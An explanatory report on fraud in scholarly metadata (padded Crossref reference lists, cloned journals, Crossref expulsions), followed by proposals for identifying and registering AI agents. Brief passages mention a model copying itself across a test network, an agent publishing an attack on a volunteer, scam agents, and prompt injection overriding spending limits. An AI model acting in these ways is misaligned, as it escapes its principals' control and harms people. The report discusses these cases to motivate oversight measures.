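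On a record like the example with 47 references, all three should agree. The list is 40 references too long, its last entry is not in the paper, and a text search fails to find 40 of the entries. Other kinds of record would separate the methods:

| Method | False references added in the middle | Genuine references replaced by the same number of false ones | Genuine list registered twice by mistake |
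|---|---|---|---|
| List length | Caught | Missed | Flagged wrongly |
| Last reference | Missed | Caught, if the last one is false | Not flagged |
| Text matching | Caught | Caught | Not flagged |

Text matching looks best in the table, but it takes the most work and has its own errors. The same reference can have a full journal title in one place and an abbreviation in the other. Software also has to extract the text from a PDF, where references run across lines, columns and pages. A strict search will report genuine references as missing, and a loose one may accept a false reference that resembles a genuine one.

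Comparing list lengths takes little enough computing to be used on a large part of the literature, and the group tried it on 47,170,721 documents. More than a million of them, a little over 2 percent, had at least five more references in their metadata than in their own lists. Not all of these are fraud, since the total will include lists registered twice and PDFs that the software misread. The total also leaves out anyone who added fewer than five references or replaced genuine references with false ones.

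Checking a million papers by hand at five minutes each would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. The search found journals and papers that benefited from many repeated references, though the repetition may be accidental. Crossref wrote in January 2025 that it had seen no evidence of a large-scale problem. That statement is true, but it isn't very reassuring while a million mismatches remain unexplained.

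Looking for suspicious patterns in the records themselves would take less work, because no one would have to open a PDF. A journal would stand out if its new articles suddenly cited dozens of its own papers, some of them a few days old. So would a researcher whose name appeared thousands of times in the reference lists of one small publisher. Honest journals also cite themselves, so these patterns could only be used to choose which papers to check first.

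### What happened to the journals and the counts

After the first study, Dimensions acknowledged the false citations and confirmed that its database reflects Crossref's data, according to Slashdot's *Researchers discover a new form of scientific fraud*. Besançon and colleagues found in 2025 that Technoscience Academy had corrected its records after Crossref investigated.

Crossref was harsher with the Jaipur journal. *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature*, published by Crossref, reports that it suspended the journal's access, took the case to its board's executive committee, and had already begun the process of revoking the journal's membership. The journal does not seem to have been expelled, since in November 2025 it was not on Crossref's list of members expelled for breaking its terms. Crossref apparently let it register papers again. On Crossref's support forum, a user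 asked for help with articles that the journal's account had registered under the wrong title, and a staff member moved them. One of the DOIs ends in 25aug288, which suggests an article from August 2025.

Cabanac told Times Higher Education that manipulation spreads to multiple places, which get "contaminated". Correcting a record at Crossref doesn't automatically correct other services' copies, because each service has to collect the new version and recalculate its counts. Even then, a grant committee that looked up a researcher's citations last year will not look again.

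Besançon thought Crossref's corrections were not enough and wanted penalties for the journals involved. But he was wary of a public blacklist, which takes a lot of work to maintain. He preferred a public record of which journals had engaged in questionable practices.

### No automatic check at registration

The first study proposed that publishers, Crossref and the citation databases check one another's data, and that outsiders audit the whole chain. Crossref has mostly relied on outsiders. In January 2025 it encouraged anyone in the community to run the new detection methods and report what they found. In April 2026 it again asked users to query the records and report inconsistencies, in a guide written with DataCite, *Why metadata matters for research integrity and how to contribute*. The draft Member Practices would ban false references, giving Crossref clearer grounds for punishing members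 who insert them, but the draft does not describe software to compare a record's references with the paper's.

Such a check would be awkward to run because Crossref holds only records and links, while the papers are on the publishers' sites, often behind a paywall. Crossref would also have to repeat the check after every update, since a publisher could pad a record after passing. Members register about 37,000 records a day, so if 2 percent were mismatched, as in the large trial, there would be roughly 740 queries a day, most of them probably about harmless errors. Crossref could still check a random sample, or only the journals that stand out, which would at least make large-scale padding riskier.

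### The bird of paradise with 6,476 citations

A later case shows that false citations can last a long time even when nobody is cheating. Since 2018 the journal *Nature Communications* has restarted its article numbers at 1 each year. In late 2025, Article 1 of 2018, on the very black feathers of birds of paradise, had 6,476 citations in Crossref and 573 in Google Scholar. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) explains the gap. These journals identify articles by number instead of page, but one of the publisher's data services gave every article a starting page of 1 and left out its number. Software that read the starting page as the article number credited Article 1 with citations of other articles in the same volume.

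In both *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports*, five of the ten most-cited articles were Article 1 of some volume. Kriváchy found the distortion in Crossref, OpenCitations and Semantic Scholar, and on the journals' own websites. It probably began around 2011.

Crossref found about 150,000 incorrect links to Springer Nature works. Roughly a quarter came from publishers' metadata, and Crossref's own matching software created the rest, according to Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links*. The faulty references gave "1" as the first page, and the old matching method, which Crossref has since changed, accepted matches too easily. This error was nearly twice the size of the Jaipur journal's fraud, and stricter rules for members would have prevented only a minority of it.

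Kriváchy told Chemistry World that even after a complete fix, the first articles will keep outperforming others for some time, because researchers are more likely to read and cite a paper that already looks popular.

### Why it mattered that the papers were public

Cabanac's group could prove both frauds because the papers were public and anyone could compare them with their Crossref records. Technoscience Academy publishes in open access, so the group used a script to collect the reference lists of more than 3,000 articles from its website. If the articles had been behind a paywall, the group would have needed a subscription to check them. The publisher also could not easily have changed the articles to match the padded records, because authors and readers already had copies.

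Anyone can count the references in a paper, but most false claims in a registry are harder to test. For example, a person can't tell who owns a recording by listening to it.

Public access to the records did not ensure that anyone checked them. The Springer Nature error remained in open databases for about 14 years, and Kriváchy found it by checking software-generated references. Cabanac found the first fraud because a program had flagged the paper for its strange wording, not its citations.

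An automatic comparison of the record with the paper also fails if the false references are in both. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes authors who add references in white type, which software can read but readers cannot see. A publisher that hid false references in the PDF this way and added them to the record would pass the automatic comparison, but not a comparison by eye.

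Other cheats write whole papers to inflate citation counts. ResearchGate, a social network for academics, lets people upload papers without peer review or verification, and *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) reports that this helps AI-generated papers with manipulated citations spread. One of its authors began investigating after finding an article on Google Scholar under their own name that they had not written. Google Scholar takes citations from the papers themselves, which protected it from padded Crossref records but is little help when a paper was written in order to cite other work.

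## Cloned journals and the revocation of Crossref members

A cloned or hijacked journal copies the title and other details of an existing one, so that researchers will pay to publish in it, thinking it is the original. Some cloners build a rival website, often for a print-only journal, so the fake becomes the only version online. Others buy a journal's lapsed web address. Anna Abalkina describes in *Journal hijacking* how a fraudulent publisher bought the address of the *Russian Law Journal* after it stopped publishing, and accepted hundreds of papers in different disciplines. Abalkina, who studies academic corruption at the Freie Universität Berlin, maintains the Retraction Watch Hijacked Journal Checker, a public list of clones. The list passed 400 entries in 2025 and grows by 70 to 80 a year, according to Retraction Watch.

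Abalkina estimates that some clones with papers in Scopus, a major index of research, could earn more than $1 million within several months. A fee as low as $25 a paper is a warning sign, but earning $1 million at that price would take 40,000 papers, so the most successful clones must charge far more. She found that 67 clones had got into Scopus since 2013 by adding their own papers to a real journal's listing, replacing the link to its homepage, or both.

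Most of these journals do not need Crossref. Some print fake DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20, although every real DOI begins with 10. But a cloner can also join Crossref and register real DOIs, which pass the simplest test a reader can apply.

### Thirteen familiar titles

In November 2024 William Black, who runs the publication database PSIref, sent Abalkina evidence about Springer Global Publications, a Crossref member with no connection to Springer Nature. Abalkina searched Crossref's records and found that the company had registered DOIs for papers in 13 journals with names like those of established ones, as she reported in *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers* (Retraction Watch, 2024). Eight imitated Elsevier journals, including *Fuel* and *The Surgeon*. Two imitated Springer journals, and the others imitated journals of three American medical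 and public health associations.

Readers who followed one of these DOIs arrived at a page that looked like the real journal's, including the cookie pop-up, but had a different web address, such as sciencedirects.com instead of Elsevier's sciencedirect.com. The company had registered sciencedirects.com on 18 September 2024, the same day as its own domain, and springer.uk.com on 11 November. Abalkina's report exposed the scheme on 25 November, within ten weeks of the September registrations.

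The DOI prefix was a clue, since Elsevier's DOIs usually begin with 10.1016 and the company's began with 10.70706. After the slash, the company imitated the publishers' style, as in 10.70706/j.fuel.2025.199281. Two of the DOIs that Abalkina listed included the year 2023, before the company's website existed, which suggests that the company was backdating papers. A reader who also looked up the Crossref record would have found a publisher whose name began with "Springer".

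The website offered to find someone to write an author's paper, analyse their data and manage the peer review, which Abalkina recognised as the services of a paper mill. She thought the company would probably promise publication in a reputable journal, then put the paper on the clone and give the author a working DOI and a link to a convincing page. This is inference, since her report includes no account from an author who had paid, and the papers on the cloned sites seemed to recycle material from elsewhere.

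### A denial that broke the rules

After Retraction Watch contacted Springer Global Publications, the company deleted the descriptions of its services and its links to the cloned papers. It replied after the report was published that it was not a publisher, ran no journals and only supplied DOIs, and that its customers were responsible for the papers and web pages (Springer Global Publications, 2024). But Retraction Watch's *Company linked to cloned journals of major publishers denies cloning journals* reports that a page still on the company's website listed 16 journals as its publications, including *JAMA Ophthalmology*. In a second letter, the company called the affair a "technical error" and offered to retract or correct the problem DOIs.

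The denial made Crossref's job easier, because Crossref did not have to prove who had built the fake pages. A company that sold DOIs to all comers should not have been a member. If the company was telling the truth, it had misdescribed itself when it applied, and if it was lying, it was running the clones. On 2 December, a week after the exposure, Retraction Watch reported that Crossref had suspended the company for misrepresentation on its application form. Crossref's Ginny Hendricks said that such cases sometimes take months but that this one was "clear cut".

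Crossref revoked the membership on 20 February 2025, by then citing fraudulent use of identifiers and metadata. The hosting provider had already taken down the company's website, but a reader of Retraction Watch noticed that the cloned journals' sites were still up.

DOI records don't include a hash, a short value computed from an article's exact contents that would show whether the article had changed. A hash would not have exposed the cloned journals, because the company wrote the records and would have supplied hashes that matched its own fakes.

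### Where the DOIs lead after an expulsion

When Crossref expels a member, the member's DOIs keep working and point to the last address registered for them, according to Crossref's *What happens to my DOIs if my membership is suspended/revoked* (2025). This protects readers of honest papers when a publisher fails. It also means that a cloned journal's genuine DOI can keep sending people to an imitation Elsevier page for as long as the page exists. If the owner lets the page's domain lapse, the next buyer controls what those people see.

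Crossref's board approved a partial remedy in July 2019, according to Crossref's *Board & governance*. The DOIs of a permanently expelled member were to lead first to a page stating that the content came from a former member, and then to the content. It is unclear whether the DOIs of the 13 cloned journals work this way, and Crossref's 2025 explanation for members does not mention a warning page. The warning would be mild anyway, because it wouldn't show whether the former member had committed fraud.

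By August 2025 Crossref was considering a metadata field to mark records that an expelled member had registered, according to a staff member in the Crossref forum discussion *Predatory publishers/journals*. This would be better than a warning page for human readers, because citation databases that copy Crossref's data could filter out the marked records automatically. But the field would also mark any sound papers the expelled publisher had put out, whose authors may have done nothing wrong.

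### Seventeen entries since 2019

Crossref publishes a list of the members it has expelled for breaking its terms. The November 2025 copy has 17 entries, the earliest from April 2019.

| Reason | Entries |
|---|---|
| OMICS Publishing Group, for breaking the terms | 1 |
| Connection to OMICS | 8 |
| Fraudulent use of identifiers and metadata | 2 |
| Misrepresentation on the application form | 2 |
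| Breaking the terms, combined with sanctions | 2 |
| Breaking the terms, with no further detail | 2 |

These entries represent even fewer separate offenders. The two for misrepresentation appear to be a single organisation, which Crossref expelled first as the Graduate School of Economics and Management and then as the University of Economic and Management. Crossref expelled about six separate parties for misconduct in more than six years, excluding the two sanctions cases and counting OMICS and its connected companies as one.

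The list excludes members expelled only for unpaid invoices or because of sanctions, members suspended but not expelled, and applicants Crossref turned down. Neither of the publishers that padded their reference lists is on it. The list is also an incomplete record of expulsions for cause. It omits Herbert Publications, whose expulsion the board ratified in July 2019 together with those of OMICS, Ashdin and Scitechnol.

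The board's published motions up to July 2026 do not name anyone Crossref has expelled since. But they don't name Springer Global Publications either, so later expulsions could also be missing.

Crossref had about 25,000 members in 2026, or roughly 1,500 for each member it has listed for expulsion since 2019. According to Crossref, more than 200 organisations were joining each month in 2025, so it was admitting as many members every three days as are on the whole list.

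### OMICS and its connected companies

OMICS published journals and ran academic conferences. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued OMICS, the related companies iMedPub and Conference Series, and their owner, Srinubabu Gedela. The FTC accused them of making deceptive claims about their journals and conferences and of hiding steep publication fees, according to its *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc*. The FTC announced that a federal court in Nevada ruled against them on 29 March 2019, entered a judgment of $50.1 million, and ordered them to get written consent from anyone they presented as associated with their journals or conferences.

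Crossref expelled OMICS two weeks later, on 12 April. Two connected companies went the same day, but six others stayed for much longer.

| Connected member | Date of expulsion | Time after OMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Ashdin Publishing; Scitechnol Biosoft | 12 April 2019 | none |
| Longdom Group | 14 August 2020 | 16 months |
| Trade Science; Insight Medical Publishing | 4 September 2020 | nearly 17 months |
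| Allied Academies; Hilaris | 30 October 2020 | over 18 months |
| Annals of Medical and Health Science Research | 9 November 2022 | nearly 43 months |

Like any shell registrant, each of these companies could keep registering DOIs in its own name during those months. The list doesn't include joining dates, so some of the companies may have joined after April 2019 and been members for less time. Much of the delay came before the executive committee of Crossref's board voted, on 29 May 2020, to expel a group of OMICS-linked members. That vote came more than 13 months after OMICS's own membership ended, and the expulsions took effect over the following five months.

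Lack of evidence doesn't explain all of this. The name iMedPub looks like a short form of Insight Medical Publishing. If they are the same business, a federal court had publicly linked it to OMICS 17 months before Crossref expelled it. For the other companies, Crossref's list gives a connection to OMICS but not the evidence for it. A registry has trouble proving common ownership because it can't demand bank statements or question witnesses under oath, as the parties to a lawsuit can. OMICS also bought existing publishers, so a familiar company could come under its control without changing its name.

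In July 2023 the board allowed staff to expel any member that they identify as a likely affiliate of OMICS, or as a company that OMICS's founder controls, unless the member can provide evidence of independent ownership. Putting the burden of proof on the member is sensible, because a publisher can document its own ownership far more easily than Crossref can uncover a hidden owner. The rule carries some risk for innocent publishers that have trouble getting official company papers, and an owner who hides behind a friend or relative may have papers that look valid. It also applies only to OMICS. The draft Member Practices of 2026 would forbid any member to hide common ownership, but would not require suspected members to prove their independence.

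An expelled organisation trying to rejoin was behind most of the applications that Crossref declined in the year to autumn 2022. It was almost certainly OMICS, since the board later described the 2019 expulsions as those of OMICS and several related entities.

### Why the list is so short

The simplest explanation would be that few Crossref members cheat. The hundreds of known clones do not disprove this, because many of them print invented DOIs and never join Crossref. A researcher could test it by looking up each of the 400 or so clones on Abalkina's list in Crossref's records, counting those with genuine DOIs and checking how many of the members responsible are on the list of expulsions. If 30 members had registered DOIs for clones and Crossref had expelled only one, fraud among members would be more common than the list of expulsions suggests.

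Crossref may also fail to notice most of the fraud. An audit of randomly chosen members would test this, because it would not depend on complaints. If Crossref closely examined 500 members and found five cheating, it could expect about 250 among 25,000. If it found none, there could still be as many as 150, at 95 percent confidence.

Or Crossref may know about misconduct but be reluctant to expel anyone, since it describes suspension and revocation as an absolute last resort. To judge that, outsiders would need yearly figures for well-founded complaints, suspensions and their outcomes. A good argument for restraint is that scholars benefit more from corrected records, such as those Technoscience Academy provided after padding its own, than from the expulsion of a publisher that then has no reason to cooperate. But a member that expects only to have to correct its records risks little by cheating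 until it is caught.

Weak detection and reluctance to act explain the known cases better than a shortage of fraud does. Two publishers with thousands of false references between them are missing from the list, and a tip exposed the Springer Global Publications scheme.

### Who found the frauds

Outsiders exposed every well-documented case, from OMICS to the cloned journals and the padded reference lists. The list does not show who reported its lesser-known members. Crossref's own staff seem to be best at recognising expelled organisations that apply again. Crossref (2026) based its draft practices mainly on the problems the community had reported most often. Its separate list of websites that display unregistered DOIs also depends on reports from others.

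Crossref owns the Retraction Watch Database and pays for its upkeep, so the two organizations are not entirely independent of each other. Retraction Watch still published a story that was awkward for Crossref, and it disclosed the funding in its reports.

Crossref already had most of the evidence against Springer Global Publications. Abalkina took the journal titles and DOIs from its records, and a DOI can't work unless the registrant supplies a web address. A program could have flagged a new member that was registering titles almost identical to Elsevier's at an address one letter away from Elsevier's. cnsodano's *Hijacked Journal Detection Toolbox* (2025), a simple tool by an outside developer, already searches Crossref's records for duplicate journal titles. Checking titles alone would raise many false alarms, since legitimate journals sometimes share a name, and Crossref treats them as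 distinct if they have different ISSNs, the numbers that identify journals. Checking the address as well would remove most of those. A cloner could avoid the check by using an unrelated address, but the fake page would be less convincing.

Neither check would catch a publisher that buys a real journal and quietly lowers its standards. *Concerns regarding stealth journal transfers and DOI mismanagement*, a post on Crossref's forum by the researcher Alberto Martín-Martín, reported that obscure companies, some linked to predatory publishers, had been buying journals already listed in selective indexes and rarely announcing it. In such cases the journal is genuine, and the new owner may be entitled to register its DOIs.

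## Proposals to give AI agents identifiers

Abalkina could trace the cloned journals to one company because Crossref's records showed who had registered their DOIs. Website operators who catch an AI agent misbehaving usually have no such record. They may see a user account, an internet address, or a program name that any other program can copy. An overview in AI Frontiers argues for agent IDs and registration because the means to identify, track and control today's agents do not yet exist. Proposals range from a number for every chat session to a register of agents modelled on the register of companies.

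### A number for each running copy

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy or session, such as one person's chat with ChatGPT. They chose this level because two sessions of the same system can behave very differently, for example if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks a single session. Aircraft tail numbers work similarly, since each leads to the maintenance history of a particular plane.

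The identifier would have two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system and offers it to users, would attach information to the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any instances that this instance started or that started it. The deployer's digital signature would make invented IDs detectable. Detecting copied IDs would also require a link between the ID and what the agent sends, so that nobody could attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

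They give three examples of how this could help. In one, a user's shopping agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and sending faulty requests to other sites. Each site can already block the agent, but it then moves on to the next. If it showed the same ID everywhere, several sites could report it to the deployer, which could shut it down.

In another example, someone about to send sensitive information to a stranger's agent wants to know whether a third party has given the agent malicious instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. An auditor could inspect the agent's history and add a certificate to its ID, but would have to read the stranger's whole conversation.

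In the last example, a scammer's agent starts several others, perhaps at different companies, to phone victims. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably trace the callers through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, unless the phone company requires an ID.

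### Who would demand an ID

Scammers do not want IDs, and honest users have little reason to ask for them, so the demand would have to come from the organisations that deal with agents. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent moves a large sum. Software could warn people about agents without one, as browsers warn about websites without HTTPS, which encrypts a connection and confirms the site's domain. HTTPS became the norm largely through this kind of pressure, without a central authority to enforce it.

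A website could also limit how fast visitors without an ID can act. The site wouldn't need to work out which visitors are agents, because few people make more than a handful of bookings an hour and a cap would barely affect them. It would still stop an agent from making thousands of bookings through one account. Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs first where agents handle money or contact people, and they would still let agents without IDs use the services.

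Deployers could issue most of the numbers automatically. A new chat would get a new ID, and a saved chat would keep its old one when the user reopened it. If a user asked for a different answer and continued from there, the new branch would get its own ID, linked to the original. A customer who trained a system further on their own data would get a new system number, linked to the old one. But deployers can only number what they see. If a user pasted an old conversation into a new chat, for example, the deployer would treat the two as unrelated.

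The information attached to an ID could also be wrong. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. An ID linked to that card could have passed every cryptographic check even though the card described an older version.

### An assistant and its three helpers

Suppose Priya asks a travel assistant to book a trip to Lisbon. A company called Wayfare runs the assistant on another company's AI model. The assistant starts three helper agents, for flights, hotels and train tickets. The hotel agent malfunctions and sends a booking site 400 requests for the same room. How the site can respond depends on whether the companies, the model and each agent have identifiers.

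| What has a number | What the site learns | What happens if the site blocks that number |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whose model it is | Every product that uses the model loses access |
| The product | That Wayfare runs it | All Wayfare's customers lose access |
| Priya's assistant | Which session is responsible, if the helper shows its link to the assistant | The assistant and its linked helpers lose access |
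| The hotel helper | Which copy sent the requests | The assistant can start another helper with a new number |

If only models and products had identifiers, a penalty for one faulty helper would also affect Wayfare's other customers. Giving helpers identifiers without linking them would let the assistant start again with a clean record, like an expelled publisher that rejoins Crossref under a new name. The links between instances are therefore the most useful part of the plan for a case like Priya's. But they exist only if Wayfare records them, and if the hotel helper runs at a second company, that company has to record the link too.

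*How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, explains why AI systems are harder to identify than people. They have no bodies, and they can copy themselves, split, merge and swarm. Even today, a "single" agent is often several instances using more than one model. Priya would probably say she used one agent, but the booking site's logs might show four.

Under ISRC rules, a recording gets a new code when creative input changes it, but not when somebody only copies it or converts the file. Instances of an agent need nearly the opposite rule. Two identical copies of an assistant need different numbers from the start, because one may read a malicious web page that the other never sees. The ISRC approach works better for the number that identifies the underlying system, where further training, much like a remix, would call for a new number.

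Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as Wayfare rewriting the assistant's standing instructions every week or giving it access to Priya's email. Chan and colleagues would change the system number when the underlying model changes, but they set no threshold for lesser changes, whereas under the ISRC handbook a recording needs no new code if its length changes by less than ten seconds. An assistant that remembers two years of conversations may also behave quite differently from when it started, yet keep the same number. Chan and colleagues mention one possible remedy, an identifier that covers an instance only between two stated times.

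### Separating the agent from the person behind it

An ID number for someone's AI assistant does not show who that person is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the earlier idea of an ID into three parts. Agent IDs still number instances. Identity binding checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. In certification, someone vouches for a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it.

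When the parts are separate, the booking site does not need to know Priya's name. A trusted intermediary could confirm that a real person stands behind the assistant and reveal that person's identity only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The 2025 paper cites the case of Michael Smith, the musician who had bots play his AI-made songs, as a reason for platforms to want identity binding. If Spotify had required a verified person behind each account, Smith would have needed thousands of real or stolen identities, but Spotify would also have had to check every honest listener.

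Certification has a worse record. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dubious sites probably had the most to gain from a certificate. Dubious operators will likewise seek certificates for agents that handle other people's money, so a certificate will be worth little unless somebody also checks the certifier.

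### A signed permission

Even if the booking site can link the assistant to Priya, it can't tell from that whether she agreed to the booking. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed statement of which person authorised which agent to do what. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that people use to log in to one site with an account from another, or to let a calendar app read their bookings.

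Priya logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers her assistant there. She then signs a digital permission called a delegation token. It refers to two other tokens, one identifying Priya and one describing the assistant. It also states what the assistant may do, when the permission expires, and where a site can check whether Priya has withdrawn it. The booking site verifies all this before accepting the booking.

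Priya could tell the assistant to spend no more than £1,000, but a malicious web page might persuade it to ignore the limit. South and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to enforce limits written in a precise, machine-readable form. An AI system can translate Priya's instructions into exact rules, which she then approves. If the assistant later tries to spend £1,400, the software blocks the payment, whatever the assistant's reasons. The weak point is the approval, since the AI may mistranslate an instruction and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading carefully.

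The helpers need limits too. In this scheme, the assistant passes on its instructions in plain language, each helper replies with an exact statement of how it has interpreted its permissions, and Priya or the assistant approves that statement. This would catch a helper that misinterpreted its task. But three helpers could each stay within the £1,000 limit and together spend £3,000, so somebody also has to divide the budget or keep a running total.

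A valid token proves that whoever controlled Priya's account authorised this assistant. How well that identifies Priya depends on the account, which could be an ordinary email address that a thief has taken over. The token is still much better evidence than the box a musician ticks to claim ownership of a recording, because it covers a specific permission that Priya cannot easily deny having given.

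Courts already apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a person can be bound by an agent's deal if outsiders reasonably believed that the agent had permission. A delegation token would let outsiders check whether an AI agent has that permission. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. But the chatbot's owner was known in that case, which is often not true when an agent visits someone else's website.

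### Registering agents like companies

Lawyers disagree about whether users or developers should pay for the harm agents do, and about whether a victim should have to prove negligence. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says every position assumes that someone can establish which agent caused the harm, and proposes a new kind of legal entity called the A-corp. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, may test something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a trial under relaxed rules. Nay, who runs an AI company, and Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's secretary of state, both support the idea.

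In the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may fail with AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Kolt also points out that operators might escape liability under existing law by not controlling their agents at all, because a person's liability for an agent can depend on how much control they had over it.

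Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent, including its function, its responsible deployer, the data it can use and how independently it acts. In return, the deployer gets limited liability, which normally stops a company's creditors from pursuing its owners. Full registration also requires a bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract for settling disputes.

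The bond is the hardest of these requirements to fake, because a deployer can misdescribe what an agent does but has to actually put up the money. However, if liability stopped at a bond of $50,000 and the agent caused $200,000 of losses, the victims would be $150,000 short. Werbach expects registration to make an insurance market possible, which could cover some of the gap. Werbach would also let courts remove the limit on liability for deployers that abuse it.

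*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a much more demanding scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A registrant would prove its identity, ideally through a national digital identity such as Singapore's Singpass, and sign two documents, one recording who created the agent and with what authority, and the other setting out what the agent may do. It would also register a cryptographic fingerprint of the system. Before each significant act, software would check that the running system still matched the registered one and that the act was within the agent's limits.

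This would be a far stronger binding than a written description. Priya's three helpers would each need an entry under the assistant's, with no more authority than the assistant had, and the registrant could cut off all of them by revoking the assistant. The plan would also set rules for a group of agents as a whole and compare records to catch steps that are each allowed but add up to something that isn't, such as the £3,000 trip. Blycha and colleagues are still simulating the system and have not yet published how much harm it prevents or how much delay the checks add. They are also developing the protocols it would use, so they have an interest in its adoption.

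EU law already imposes a narrower duty. Blycha and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, among others, and a provider must register a system with a listed use even if it decides that the system is not high-risk. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but does not link that record to what the system does when it runs. Most agents probably fall outside the duty, and Wayfare's travel assistant almost certainly would.

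### Agents that nobody registers

If a developer publishes a model for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a deployer that could issue an ID or refuse service. The operator may not even be a person. Anthropic researchers, cited by Blycha and colleagues, found that an openly available model copied itself to every machine in an eight-machine test network in four out of five trials, although they had made the machines trivially easy to break into.

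Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* examines an essay that concedes the problem and would put the duty on everyone the agent has to deal with. Even an agent with no owner must buy computing power, move money and make contracts, so computing and payment companies would be liable for dealing with an unregistered one. Blycha and colleagues rely on the same idea and compare it to the rules for ships, which must be registered with a flag state before they can lawfully make international voyages.

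How well an ID requirement prevents harm depends on what the agent needs. An agent that sells stolen data needs to receive money and may well be stopped when it tries to collect payment. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a software volunteer, needs only websites that let it post. Someone phoned by a scam agent won't ask for its registration, and an agent working through its user's own browser can look just like the user. IDs can also be lent, although Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. It would be harder to stop someone with an ID from buying things for someone without one, which they compare to buying alcohol for a minor.

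A payment company with this duty will turn away many harmless agents if it risks a large penalty for serving an unregistered one and loses only a small fee by refusing. Broughel's title recalls Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme from 2013 that pressured banks over customers such as payday lenders. Critics blamed it for lawful businesses losing their accounts.

### What an ID reveals, and what it costs

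An ID that stays the same across websites works like a tracking cookie. The airline, the hotel and the train company could pool their records of Priya's assistant and work out where she goes and what she can afford. Leaked records would help criminals pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the sites those targets' agents visit most. Advertisers or political campaigns could try to influence particular people's agents. Someone who stole the ID could commit fraud in Priya's name, so Chan and colleagues warn investigators against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

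One way to protect Priya's privacy is to give her assistant a different pseudonym on each site. The airline and the hotel then can't combine their records, but they also can't see that the same agent has cheated both of them. Only the issuer can link the pseudonyms, so the privacy risk shifts to the issuer. In South and colleagues' scheme, an identity provider such as Google could follow an agent from service to service. They note that digital credentials held by Priya herself would avoid this but would take more work to deploy widely. Blycha and colleagues would keep names in private records instead of the public register. This protects people from strangers but not from a government that can demand the records.

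If big websites required IDs, the burden would fall hardest on small developers and people who run their own agents, who might have to use a large deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues HTTPS certificates automatically. That would make IDs cheap, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a domain, not that they are honest. An agent ID issued just as automatically would show that the same agent had come back, but not who is responsible for it.

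Checking each agent individually would be impossible. If Wayfare booked a million trips a day with three helper agents each, it would create three million registry entries a day, about 80 times the number of records Crossref receives daily from all its members. Software could issue that many identifiers, but people could only check Wayfare itself.

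## Working registries of AI agents

Several registries already accept entries for AI agents or the tools they use. One of the most detailed is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which names agents after web domains. According to *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* (Huang, 2025), the domain seller GoDaddy had opened an early version to the public by 20 November 2025. GoDaddy built it on a design that Huang helped to write.

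### A name that starts from a domain

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed agent names with six parts, such as `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. The parts give the agent's communication protocol, its own name, what it does, its provider, its version and an extra label, here for the US health privacy law HIPAA. The format alone would not stop someone else from registering as AcmeCorp before the company did. Huang and colleagues thought a body like ICANN, which oversees domain names, might have to decide who could use each provider name.

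*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) shortens the name to the fixed opening ans://, a version number and a domain. Wayfare, the company behind Priya's travel assistant, could register ans://v1.0.0.assistant.wayfare.example. Each domain already has a single holder, so ANS needs no new body to settle who owns a name. The shorter format also leaves less room to advertise a skill or a legal standard in the name, though an entry can still include a description of up to 150 characters.

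An ANS name covers a version of a service, not a running copy of it, so Priya's assistant has the same name as every other Wayfare customer's. The capacity that Courtney and colleagues specify, 1,000 registrations an hour, is far too low for registering each copy. At that rate, it would take 125 days to register the three million helper agents Wayfare uses in one day.

### Keys and certificates

To register, Wayfare generates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and it gives out the public key so that others can check its signatures. A booking site can check that a visitor is Wayfare by sending it a random number and asking for a signed copy. An impostor can copy the public key but can't sign without the private key.

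The booking site still has to know that the public key belongs to Wayfare and not to the impostor. It can check this with a certificate, a small signed file in which a certificate authority declares that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The certificate authority is an organisation that the site's software already trusts.

### From application to active entry

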